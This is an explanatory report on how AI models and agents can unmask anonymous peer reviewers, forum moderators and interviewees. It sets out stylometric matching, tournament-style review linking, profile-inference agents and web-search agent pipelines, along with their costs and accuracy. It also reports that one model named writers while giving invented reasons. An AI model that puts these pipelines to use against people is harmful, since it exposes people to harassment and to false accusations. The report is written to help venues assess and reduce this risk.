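Similar evidence now exists for peer review. Many large conferences require people who submit papers to review other submissions, so a reviewer's own paper may be in the same public collection as the unsigned review. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tested whether software could match a review to a paper by the same person. They took 298 signed reviews from F1000, a publisher that names its reviewers, and removed the names. For each review, they compiled a median of 414 papers in the same broad field, one of which was by the reviewer.

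The system compared the review with each paper's title, its abstract, and its authors' written reply to their own reviewers. It scored technical vocabulary and writing style, masking technical terms, numbers and citations when it measured style. A language model then read the 20 best candidates more closely. The reviewer's own paper ranked first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. With a stronger model for the last step, it ranked first for 56.4%.

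A correct match gives the searcher a paper and narrows the possible reviewers to its authors. If the venue later publishes the paper with its authors' names, there may be three or four people to consider. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the reviewer's paper was always among the candidate papers, while some reviewers at a real conference have submitted nothing. But the authors' replies gave the system text close to a review, written by the same person for a similar purpose, and many conferences publish those replies.

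### Language models that need no samples

Searchers no longer have to collect samples of some writers' work, because language models learn from a large share of the public web, where texts often appear beside their authors' names. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving 125 words of an unpublished column to Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asking who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

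Piper writes political columns and the passage was the start of one, so the subject alone ruled out most people. She then tried other kinds of writing, and Opus 4.7 also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. To check that the model was not using her account details, she ran the test in a private mode and through the developer interface, and asked a friend to run it on his own computer.

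Other writers tried the test on themselves. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 words of another to identify her. Jeff Kaufman reports in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) that Opus 4.7 recognised him in three short texts, including an email. ChatGPT and Gemini did too, but none of the three models recognised him in his college application drafts from 2003. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model recognised its writer Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book was already public, so the model may have memorised the passage.

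All of these people have published a great deal. The model failed when Piper tested it on passages by friends who publish little under their own names. Other people reported that it failed on their writing too, or that it identified them only when the subject matter revealed who they were. Successes make better stories than failures, so the published accounts probably make the model look more reliable than it was.

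### Wrong names and invented reasons

Some of the failures are more worrying for reviewers than the successes. One of Piper's friends had little writing online and gave permission to test some of her messages from a private chat group. Opus 4.7 didn't name her, but it did name two of her close friends from the same group, including Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. It also attributed a second friend's writing to another friend.

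Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from those around them. If she is right, a model might well attribute a student's review to the supervisor who taught the student to write reviews and has published far more. The accusation would be wrong, but it would seem plausible to people who knew them both.

A reader offered another explanation. Piper often asks new models to guess who wrote a text, and accounts of this may have entered the training data, so a model might name her whenever someone asks it to identify an author. This could explain the wrong guess that named her, but not the other friends or McArdle's results. A second reader at first got different names for Piper's text, many of them from a list of favourite writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

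The model's reasons were often nonsense. One was that a film Piper had reviewed was famously popular in a movement she belongs to, which she doubts. Piper believes that models pick up on patterns they can't describe and make up the reasoning afterwards. The reasons can be false even when the name is correct, so a chair who receives a name with a page of careful reasoning should not assume that the reasoning produced the name.

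Better tests need controls that these writers did not have. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of this ability, recommends testing the model separately on people whose writing was never in its training data and people whose writing may have been. It also recommends altering the texts, for example by shuffling sentences or masking names, to see what the model relies on.

### The dispute over Opus 4.8

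After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, several people found that the test no longer worked. One blogger with a small readership, whom Opus 4.7 had often recognised, reported that the new model refused much more often and never guessed correctly. Another writer had to press the model four times before it would guess, and its first twenty names were all wrong. Yet Opus 4.8 had recognised the same writer another time from 500 words.

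People disagreed about whether Opus 4.8 was less able than Opus 4.7 to identify writers by their style, or only less willing. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained it to decline such requests. They argued that the ability comes from learning to predict vast amounts of web text, and that later training to be cautious would hide it without removing it. Others noted that Opus 4.8 had also done worse than Opus 4.7 on at least one unrelated benchmark, which suggested a broader decline.

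A few people testing their own writing could not settle whether a model is unable to identify an author or only cautious about doing so. A reply that it can't do the task looks much the same in either case, and a long attempt to persuade it may give it hints about the answer. The difference matters for reviewers because one model's caution protects them only until a searcher tries another model.

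### Tests on thousands of texts

Results from later models have removed most of the doubt that AI can identify reviewers from their writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported tests in which models received a single text, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews from ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public.

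This result is surprising for such short texts. By the formula for equally likely candidates, a searcher choosing among 3,000 researchers needs a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to be right half the time, and style alone probably doesn't provide that much. But a review also shows which methods the reviewer knows, what they object to and whose work they want cited, and a model trained on a field's papers can draw on information about who works on what. The 55% reflects style and these other clues together, so a reviewer who disguised only their style might still be recognisable.

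The model did even better on some other texts. It named the reviewer for 78% of reviews from Nature journals and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, all published after its training data ended. For research papers on the preprint site arXiv, it named at least one author 46% of the time. In another 2026 study, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, models correctly named papers' authors 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

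Desai and colleagues also got results that fit Piper's experience that little-known writers are safer. They gave models only a person's name and asked for a rating of how familiar that person was. The rating predicted whether the model could recognise the person's writing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 78% of public reviews by people it rated as familiar, but was right less than 2% of the time for writers it rated as completely unfamiliar. More computation helped most for writers between these extremes. Running Fable 5.2 at its highest effort instead of its lowest raised accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated as slightly familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for those it rated as very familiar.

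A searcher can also use the model's stated confidence to judge fairly well which answers to believe. When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. A searcher who discarded the less confident answers would make far fewer false accusations than the 55% figure implies. The models rarely refused, so whatever had happened to Opus 4.8 did not give reviewers lasting protection.

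The 55% figure calls for caution because it comes from a recent preprint and depends on private reviews, which will make it hard for other teams to check. Machine-learning researchers also have more public writing than people in many other fields. The reviews were six years old, and a student who reviewed for ICML in 2020 may be a well-known researcher by 2026, with years of later papers for a model to learn from. The figure might be lower for today's student reviewers, but their reviews could become easier to identify as they publish more, and anyone who has saved a review can try to identify its writer later.

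### An agent that gathers and measures samples

When a model can't already recognise the writer, a searcher has to find candidates and collect samples of their writing, and an AI agent can do both. Zhang and Zhang built such an agent for news articles in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (February 2026). It is meant both to identify writers and to advise them on hiding their style.

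The agent first extracts an article's topic, date and likely publisher. It uses these to search for journalists who might have written the article and gathers examples of their work. It then compares the article with each candidate's writing using Stylometry-Assisted LLM Analysis (SALA). Ordinary software measures features such as sentence length, punctuation, readability and variety of words, and the language model adds its own description of tone and style. Finally, the model uses the two sets of measurements to judge how likely it is that one person wrote both texts.

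The measurements were meant to correct the model's tendency to find large differences between articles when it compared them by impression alone, even when both were in the same formal news style. With one target journalist and 500 samples of that journalist's work, impressions alone gave an F1 score of 0.681 and SALA gave 0.827. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is high only when both are high.

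These scores are less impressive than they look. The target had written half of the test articles, so a program that attributed every article to the target would score 0.667 on the usual definition of F1. SALA reached 0.674 with only ten samples. When it had to choose among ten targets, its score with full data fell to 0.363. Some of the measurements, such as the number of different words, also depend on an article's length, so part of the signal may come from how long each journalist's articles usually are.

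The agent did much worse when it had to find the candidates itself. Using web search and its own knowledge, it put the right journalist on a list of 20 for 1.2% of articles, and it never identified anyone correctly. When Zhang and Zhang then gave it a prepared database of journalists and their earlier articles, the right journalist was on the list for 78.1% of articles, and the agent's first choice was correct for 7.8%.

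A published committee list would help an agent include the right reviewer among its candidates, as the database did for journalists. Matching would still be difficult, since even when the right journalist was among the candidates, SALA's first choice was correct only 12.5% of the time. But SALA ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and late-2026 models now give far better results for well-known writers in response to plain questions. It is still unclear how well a current model would do with SALA's tools and samples of a little-known reviewer's writing, which is probably the most important open question for committees with many students.

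### What raises or lowers the risk

Someone running a review process can estimate each reviewer's exposure to stylometry from a few facts:

- Longer reviews are easier to attribute. Nanavati and colleagues found that short ones were generally the hardest to classify, though they are also less useful to authors. No length is safe for everyone, since Opus 4.7 needed 125 words from Piper and more than 1,000 from McArdle.
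- More known samples raise the risk, especially when there were few to begin with. For bloggers with 40 to 50 known posts instead of the average 20, Narayanan and colleagues' accuracy rose from 20% to between 30% and 35%. SALA improved little beyond about 300 articles.
- Samples of the same kind of writing are the most revealing. Old signed reviews are the best match for a new review, and replies to reviewers are probably next. Papers, blogs and emails are further away, although a paper can still reveal a reviewer's expertise.
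- Reviewers whom language models already know are at risk even if the searcher has no samples. A chair can get a rough idea by asking a current model how familiar it is with each name on a public committee list, without giving it any reviews.

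## Linking anonymous reviews written by the same person

A searcher who can't name a reviewer from one review may still be able to find other reviews by the same person. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) explain in *AIDBench* that conferences typically give reviewers a random identifier for each paper, and readers normally can't connect one identifier with another. Linking combines a reviewer's separate anonymous reviews into something like a pseudonym's posting history, which the reviewer never chose to have.

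### What a searcher gains from a link

When a searcher has linked several reviews, an identifying detail in any one of them reveals who wrote them all. Suppose one review in twenty contains such a detail, perhaps a mention of an unpublished result. If these details occur independently, the chance of identifying the writer is 5% from one review, 23% from five linked reviews, and 64% from twenty.

Reviewers can also be identified through no mistake of their own. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), reports that someone exploited the OpenReview fault to collect and release the identities of reviewers for many of its 2026 submissions. A searcher could use those reviewers' 2026 reviews as samples of known authorship and link them to the same people's anonymous reviews from earlier years.

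Linked reviews also give stylometry more text to work with. *Exploring Linkablility of Community Reviewing* (2011) measured this using about 1.08 million reviews by 1,997 people on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. One version of the software, which counted only pairs of adjacent letters, picked the right person 11.7% of the time when given one anonymous review, 62.9% with five by the same person, 87.5% with ten and 97.1% with twenty. The average review had 149 words, so twenty contain about as much text as seven conference reviews. Conference reviewers would be harder to match, though, because the software had at least 270 known reviews by each Yelp user for comparison.

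A link can also shrink the candidate pool. In the earlier example with 12 candidates, style evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 made Candidate A 65% likely to be the reviewer. Suppose a linked review shows that the writer also knows a second specialty, and only Candidate A and two others work in it. With three candidates left, the same style evidence makes her 91% likely to be the reviewer. But if the link is wrong, the nine discarded candidates may include the real reviewer.

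Linking anonymous reviews can harm a reviewer even if nobody learns their name. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives the example of a merchant who takes offence at reviews from one account and looks for the same person's other accounts to harass them. An author could similarly collect a harsh reviewer's other reports and attack them all in public.

### A tournament among reviews

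Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested linking on 147,367 anonymous reviews from ICLR's public archive, covering 23,889 papers submitted to the 2023, 2024 and 2025 conferences. (The SALA study of news articles is separate work by authors with the same surnames.) Their method, DAS, takes one review and looks for others by the same person, without any names or signed samples.

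Having a language model read every review would take a lot of compute, so DAS first filters them with an embedding model, which takes less. The embedding model converts each review into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. DAS keeps the 2,000 reviews whose numbers are closest to the target's.

It then shuffles these into groups of ten. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main test, compares each group with the target on features such as sentence length, tone and word choice, and keeps the two reviews most likely to be by the target's writer. Three rounds reduce the 2,000 reviews to 400, then 80, then 16.

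The best match in each group earns two points in the first round, and the runner-up earns one. These values multiply by five with each round, so the third round awards 50 and 25 points. DAS runs the whole tournament five times with new random groups and adds up the points, so a matching review that meets two strong rivals early in one tournament can still do well overall. The 20 reviews with the most points form the final list.

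Zhang and Zhang report that each tournament costs about one dollar and takes two to three minutes, so a full search costs about five dollars. They also report that a tournament uses about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That can't be right, because the model has to read 2,000 reviews in the first round alone. The figure may refer to a single group. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would not deter someone with a grudge.

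### Eleven hits in 25 cases

Only the organisers know who wrote ICLR's reviews, so Zhang and Zhang recruited nine volunteers, who submitted 25 of their own reviews. For each review, a website returned a ranked list of 20 others, and the volunteer reported how many of those they had also written.

| Part of the list | Cases with at least one match | Share | Chance, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
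| Top 5 | 7 of 25 | 28% | 0.03% |
| Top 10 | 10 of 25 | 40% | 0.07% |
| Top 15 | 11 of 25 | 44% | 0.10% |
| Top 20 | 11 of 25 | 44% | 0.13% |

The sample is very small. Even if the 25 cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 27% to 63% for the top 20 and about 14% to 48% for the top 5. The cases are not independent, because each volunteer supplied nearly three on average. Four or five people with unusual habits could account for all 11 hits.

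The labels are also self-reported. Most people can probably recognise their own reviews, but nobody could check the volunteers' answers. Zhang and Zhang kept only the totals to protect the volunteers, which was sensible but means that no one can audit the result.

A hit is also much weaker than an identification. If each successful list contained one matching review, only 11 of the 500 listed reviews were correct, a precision of about 2%. DAS always returns 20 reviews, so a searcher can't tell the 11 useful lists from the 14 useless ones without other evidence.

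The paper miscalculates the success rate expected by chance. An appendix gives it as 0.014% for an example with 44,770 reviews, four of them by the target's writer, and a list of 20, but those inputs give about 0.18% (20 × 4 / 44,770). The printed formula uses six matching reviews instead of four, which would give about 0.27%. The conclusion changes little, since 44% is more than 150 times the highest of these figures.

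Comparing DAS with random guessing is a bigger problem, because conferences give reviewers papers in their own specialties. Suppose someone's five reviews all belong to a topic with 500 reviews. A searcher who starts with one of the five and picks 20 others from that topic at random has about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the remaining four, without considering style. Topic could therefore explain some of the 11 hits. The filter makes this more likely, because embedding models respond more to a text's meaning than to its style. Wen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote DAS, made this point about embedding models in 2024.

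Linking two reviews on the same narrow topic reveals little new about the writer's expertise, so these links, which are the easiest to find, may narrow the candidate pool the least. This matters even to a searcher who doesn't care whether a match came from topic or style.

### Why blogs and emails gave higher figures

DAS did much better on other kinds of text. When Zhang and Zhang searched 15,000 blog posts by 1,500 people, the top 20 results included another post by the same person in 94% of cases. For 8,700 emails from 174 employees of Enron, an energy company, the figure was 88%.

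These searches were easier partly because each person had more texts to find: nine other posts for each blogger and 49 other emails for each Enron employee. Picking 20 texts at random would succeed about 1% of the time for the blogs and 11% for the emails. Bloggers also tend to write repeatedly about the same parts of their lives, and people reuse greetings and sign-offs in their emails, while reviews usually have neither.

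The blog test shows that the tournament helps. When Zhang and Zhang replaced its repeated rounds with a single round, the top-20 success rate fell from 94% to 68%. Unlike in the ICLR result, they knew who wrote the texts in this comparison.

### Separating style from topic

The threat to peer review was a motivation for AIDBench, the earlier benchmark by Wen and colleagues, but the benchmark contained no conference reviews. It tested models on research papers, emails, blogs, film reviews and *Guardian* articles. The *Guardian* test is the most relevant here because a model that matched articles by topic would get the answers wrong. The matching pairs were articles by one writer on different topics, and the non-matching pairs were articles by different writers on the same topic.

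Given 50 matching pairs and 150 non-matching ones, GPT-4-turbo found 55% of the matches, but only 45.5% of the pairs it called matches were matches. It must therefore have accepted about 22% of the non-matching pairs, so it was only about 2.5 times as likely to accept a matching pair as a non-matching one. Baichuan2 called nearly every pair a match. Both models are old, and GPT-4-turbo was much more precise on the other collections, where topic could help it.

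More recently, Wang and Luo used software to match reviews to their writers' own papers. In one test they hid about half of the words, including every noun, adjective and number, and compared only style. The software ranked the right paper in its top ten for 19.5% of reviews, compared with 5.3% by chance. Three existing programs for recognising authors lost most of their accuracy on the masked texts, which suggests that they had relied largely on topic. Writing style therefore carries over between texts by the same reviewer, but a test that doesn't hide the topic will overstate how much.

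### Results from newer models

There seems to be no published replication of the ICLR experiment, either by another team or with verified labels. Wang and Luo used verified labels, but they tried to match a review to the reviewer's paper, not to other reviews by the same person. Their test still gives some idea of how DAS might improve.

Wang and Luo also used a cheap filter to pick the best candidate papers for a language model to read. The filter discarded the right paper for about a third of reviews, and a better language model could not recover it. For 20 of the reviews, they had GPT-6 Astra read every candidate paper. The right paper was in the top ten for 95% of them, compared with 80% when Astra read only the filtered list. Reading every paper cost about $11 per review.

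DAS probably loses matches in the same way, although Zhang and Zhang don't report how often its filter removed every matching review. DAS also used a much weaker model than Astra. A searcher in late 2026 could probably do better than 44%, but nobody has measured by how much.

Linking reviews is more useful to a searcher when a model can name a reviewer from a single text. Desai and colleagues studied 15,136 ICML reviews by 3,342 people, or about four and a half reviews each. If a model confidently identified the writer of one review, links could expose three or four others, including any too short or too ordinary for the model to recognise. For reviewers whom models can't identify from a single text, linking may be the only way to gather enough text to compare with signed writing.

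### What a venue that publishes its reviews should conclude

Venues differ greatly in how much of their review record they publish. According to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), ICLR is the only top AI conference that publishes the complete review record of every submission, while others such as NeurIPS release a selected part. If a reviewer writes five reviews in a year, a complete archive contains all five. If the venue publishes reviews only for the 30% of papers it accepts, there is about a 53% chance that at most one of the five appears, leaving no two reviews from that year to link.

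Publishing the authors' names for rejected papers adds to the risk. Under ICLR's 2027 policies, all submissions lose their anonymity when reviewing ends, so a searcher who matches a review to the reviewer's own submission will get a short list of names even if ICLR rejected that paper.

A venue should also assume that publication is permanent, because anyone can save a copy of the archive. Delaying release protects reviewers only until the reviews come out. The organisers of COLING 2020, a computational linguistics conference, took more care than most. According to *NLPeer* (2022), they asked reviewers for permission, warned them that others might work out who wrote the texts, and promised a two-year wait. Reviewers donated about 1,500 reviews, but they weighed the risk before the models that searchers use today existed.

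Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022), in *Yes-Yes-Yes*, describe a similar system at ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several computational linguistics conferences. Reviewers choose whether to donate their reviews after being warned that they could be identified, and their names stay off the data unless they ask for credit. A review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. Donors also sign an irrevocable licence, because researchers need the collection to stay the same. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) reports that the system was adding reviews every two months. Donating in every round creates a larger set of reviews by the same person, which makes linking easier, so the warning should cover past donations as well as new ones.

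A programme chair can measure the risk of linking better than Zhang and Zhang could, because the chair knows who wrote every review. Desai and colleagues show how to do this without sharing reviewers' names. Their co-author Hal Daumé III, who had been a programme co-chair of ICML 2020, ran all the experiments on its reviews himself, with ethics approval, and shared only totals. A chair could test linking on a few hundred reviews in the same way. The test should compare the results with random picks from the same topic, count both correct and false links, and give the chair results for individual reviewers as well as an average.

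## Identifying a moderator from a long posting history

A forum moderator's posts all carry the same username, so a searcher doesn't have to work out which ones share an author, as they would with anonymous reviews. A moderator who has used one account for eight years may have written thousands of public comments, most of them unrelated to moderation. The candidate pool is much larger than a reviewer's, since almost anyone could moderate a forum about cooking or cars, but the searcher also has far more evidence for narrowing it.

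Most of the evidence that identifies a moderator is in what they say about their life, and writing style adds less. Moderation notices reveal little, and moderators often paste them from a template, so the evidence comes mainly from the moderator's other posts under the same name.

### How harmless facts add up

A hypothetical moderator of a large gaming forum has, over eight years, complained about roadworks in her city, described night shifts as a hospital pharmacist, corrected someone's Portuguese by mentioning that she grew up speaking it, and apologised for a late reply because she had choir practice. If the city has 500,000 adults and one in 1,000 is a hospital pharmacist, there are 500 candidates. If one in 20 of those grew up speaking Portuguese, 25 remain, and if one in 25 of those sings in a choir, only one is left. This calculation treats the facts as independent. If they were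 not, for example because the hospital had its own choir, a few more candidates might remain, but eight years of posts would contain many other facts that could soon rule them out.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that automatically collects personal facts from users' posts. One agent plans the search, a second fetches posts, a third extracts facts, and a fourth resolves contradictions between them. Du and colleagues ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each in five months, and it inferred an average of 86 facts per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier. Some inferences were indirect. In one example, a user's worry about fitting into a small sports car hints at his height.

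Du and colleagues then manually filtered LinkedIn profiles using the inferred facts. They sampled five users from each of several activity levels. For users with fewer than 300 comments, AutoProfiler found about 28 facts, and 88 LinkedIn profiles matched them. For users with more than 800 comments, it found 99 facts, and only 10 profiles matched. For ten users chosen because their facts seemed especially identifying, the filters left five or fewer profiles, and in one case only one.

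Nobody knew who these Reddit users were, so nobody could check whether the remaining profiles included the right person. Some of the users may not have had a LinkedIn profile, in which case even a unique match would be the wrong person. The experiment is good evidence that more posts mean fewer candidates, but it can't show how often a search finds the right person. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, the first step, building a profile, took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

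### An agent that searches the web

Lermen and colleagues tested the full process of finding a person's name from their posts, using people whose identities they could check. They started with 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, personal web addresses, account handles and other details that directly identified the user. An AI agent then used the edited summary to search the web for that person.

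The edited summaries could still mention a university, an age range, hobbies, a local café or a well-known colleague, on the grounds that searching for a café, for example, finds the café and not its customers. A careful moderator might also consider such details safe to post.

Lermen and colleagues ran the same test on two smaller groups of Reddit users. One group posted in academic forums under usernames that revealed their real names, and the other had posted their LinkedIn addresses when asking for comments on their CVs.

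| Group | Tested | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

(The published counts for Hacker News leave one person unaccounted for.)

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so someone angry about a decision by a team of 20 moderators could try to identify all of them for $20 to $80. They would have less need to know which moderator made the decision.

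The results for the career forum suggest that posting only in general terms protects some people. Once the direct identifiers were removed, many of these users' comments were general talk about software engineering, with no employer or project to search for. A moderator who has only discussed the forum's subject might be similarly hard to find. The academics were easier to find, but the agent gave a wrong name for 5 of the 18 people it named. With a group this small, the true precision could plausibly be between about 49% and 88%.

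### The four-stage method

The agent relied on commercial web search, whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so it was hard to tell how much the language model contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed collection of profiles in four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. Applied to the invented moderator, it would work like this:

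1. In the extract stage, a language model reads her comments and summarises what they reveal about her: a hospital pharmacist in a particular city who speaks Portuguese and sings in a choir. In one of the Reddit tests, the model also took account of where people posted, since someone who often posts in a city's forum probably lives there.
2. In the search stage, an embedding model finds the candidate profiles most similar to the summary. This might produce 100 people, many of them pharmacists and most of them obviously wrong to a human reader.
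3. In the reason stage, a language model compares those 100 with the summary and picks the best match, or none. A stronger model then examines that one match more closely. It might reject a pharmacist who qualified two years after the moderator first complained about night shifts.
4. In the calibrate stage, the system uses the stronger model's stated confidence to decide whether to give a name or abstain.

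The main test was the earlier search for LinkedIn users' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When Lermen and colleagues set the required confidence high enough for 99% precision, the system still found 45.1% of the accounts. With only the extract and search stages, it found 4.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having language models compare the candidates, much as a patient investigator would. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference.)

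An older method found 0.1%. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published it in 2008 and used it to identify people in film ratings that Netflix had released without names. It compares lists of ratings and gives more weight to rare films than to popular ones. Lermen and colleagues adapted it to compare 332 professional attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

The contrast between 45.1% and 0.1% exaggerates how much better language models are at matching, because the older method was designed for neat tables of ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using the Netflix data itself. Each method received a few slightly altered ratings by one person and had to find that person among 1,000 records. With four ratings, the older method succeeded up to 91.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 94.8% of the time. With two,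 the older method succeeded 60.2% of the time, GPT-5 79.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%. So language models are only somewhat better when the data are already tidy. The bigger change is that a searcher can now start from ordinary conversation, which is all that most moderators leave behind.

### More candidates and more posts

In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend and estimated a recall of 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. A similar calculation for Reddit users gave 35% among a million.

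Nobody has run the system on pools that large. The Reddit estimate extrapolates from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to one a hundred times larger than the largest tested, and Lermen and colleagues advise reading it with wide margins of error. A lead moderator can reasonably conclude that a large pool no longer guarantees safety, but shouldn't treat 35% or 45% as the probability that a searcher will find a particular moderator.

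The amount that someone has posted matters at least as much. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones. They treated each person's activity in the two places as separate accounts and tried to match them. The profiles contained only film reviews, with no jobs or home towns. Recall depended heavily on how many film titles the two halves had in common:

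| Film titles in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Liking one popular film does almost nothing to identify someone, but having similar opinions of ten films, some of them obscure, is much more unusual. The increase in recall probably isn't all due to the shared titles, because people with ten films in common also tend to have written more, and in more detail, about each. Either way, someone who posts a lot can become recognisable through a subject that seems unrelated to their identity. The table also shows that most users were safe from this particular search. Nearly half had only one title in common, and overall recall was 8.5%.

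Moderators who worry about an old account sometimes abandon it and start a new one. Lermen and colleagues tested something similar by splitting Reddit users' histories into two parts with a year's gap between them. Among 10,000 candidates, the system correctly linked about a third of the earlier parts to the later ones at 99% precision. A new username is therefore weak protection for someone who keeps discussing the same job, city and hobbies. To exclude bots, the test left out usernames ending in "mods" and accounts averaging more than 24 comments a day, so it probably excluded shared moderation accounts and the busiest moderators too.

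### People who try to stay hidden

All of these tests share a weakness that is hard to avoid. Researchers can check whether a name is right only if they already know who the person is, and people whose identities are known are usually not hiding. Lermen and colleagues removed the Hacker News users' links to LinkedIn, but those users had still posted for years without minding being recognised. A moderator who has hidden her name from the start may never have mentioned her employer, or may have changed a few details on purpose.

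Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They argue, however, that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for people who hide, because a well-calibrated system would not make more mistakes about them. Even if this is right, precision would fall. The agent gave wrong names for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users. Suppose it also made 25 wrong guesses about 338 more careful people but correctly identified only 34 of them, or 10%. It would be right about 58% of the 59 people it named, instead of 90%. A careful moderator would be less likely to be found, but a searcher's accusation would be more likely to name the wrong person.

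The tests may also understate the threat, because Lermen and colleagues used models available around the start of 2026, such as GPT-5.2, and more capable models would probably do better. In the LinkedIn test, having the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. Some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data. That would make the tests less informative about reasoning, but a moderator whose posts were also in the training data could still be identified.

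Ko and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people who had never volunteered any link to their names. They used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with the users' names removed. They picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent based on Google's Gemini with access to the web. People generally type searches without expecting an audience, but the agent proposed identities for ten of the 40 users that the researchers could confirm against public records. These histories contained many more clues than a typical one, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would identify ordinary users.

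### Scientists in redacted interviews

The tests closest to an expert gatekeeper's situation used interviews in which scientists described their own work. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted about how people use AI in their jobs, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. The AI had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, so the transcripts were full of specialised methods and problems.

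In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first had a language model pick out the 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each project, listed reasons for and against each candidate, and rated its confidence. It was very confident about seven interviews. Li compared the transcripts and publications by hand and accepted six of these matches. In the seventh case, the scientist's paper was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by a similar group of authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

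A matching paper usually gives the searcher only a short list of authors. But some of Li's matches were theses or dissertations, which have one author and so identified the interviewee.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the interviews in which scientists discussed past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine correct and rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted the proposed scientists' public profiles. Precision was therefore 82%, although with only 11 names the true figure could easily be 55% or 95%. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities in the same set of interviews but could not tell whether these were the same six people as Li's.

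Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct identities, so researchers produced all of these figures by comparing transcripts with public documents by hand. This check is not fully independent, because the person checking a match is persuaded largely by the same details that led the agent to it. A thesis that matches an interview on method, timeline and results is still strong evidence, and three separate teams have each found several convincing matches. The matches involved a minority of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues matched nine people, which is 27% of the 33 they tried but only 7% of the 125 interviewed.

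The interviews have an important advantage over the Hacker News test, because the scientists hadn't linked their transcripts to their names and Anthropic had tried to redact them. One reader of an online summary by Lermen and colleagues objected that most of the test users weren't trying to stay anonymous, and another called the interviews the closest thing to a proper test. Peer reviews are less like the interviews, because a reviewer mostly describes someone else's work, usually in a few hundred words. Reviewers also aren't asked the follow-up questions that Li noticed had drawn out some of the most identifying details. A moderator or maintainer who talks at length about their own projects is more like the interviewees.

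Li also points out that the risk can grow after publication, because an interview about unpublished work may match a paper that appears a year later. A moderator who once described an unfinished project has the same problem, since the comment stays up as more information about the project becomes public.

### A reported plan to identify Wikipedia editors

Evidence that organisations want to identify pseudonymous gatekeepers predates most of this research. In January 2025, The Forward's *Scoop* reported on documents from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, that described a plan to "identify and target" volunteer Wikipedia editors who, according to Heritage, were abusing their position by publishing antisemitic content. Wikipedia's editors mostly work under pseudonyms, and they are gatekeepers as well as writers because they decide what stays in its articles. Bri, Svensson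 Glad and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Will you be targeted?*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that it wasn't clear what kind of antisemitism the effort was meant to address.

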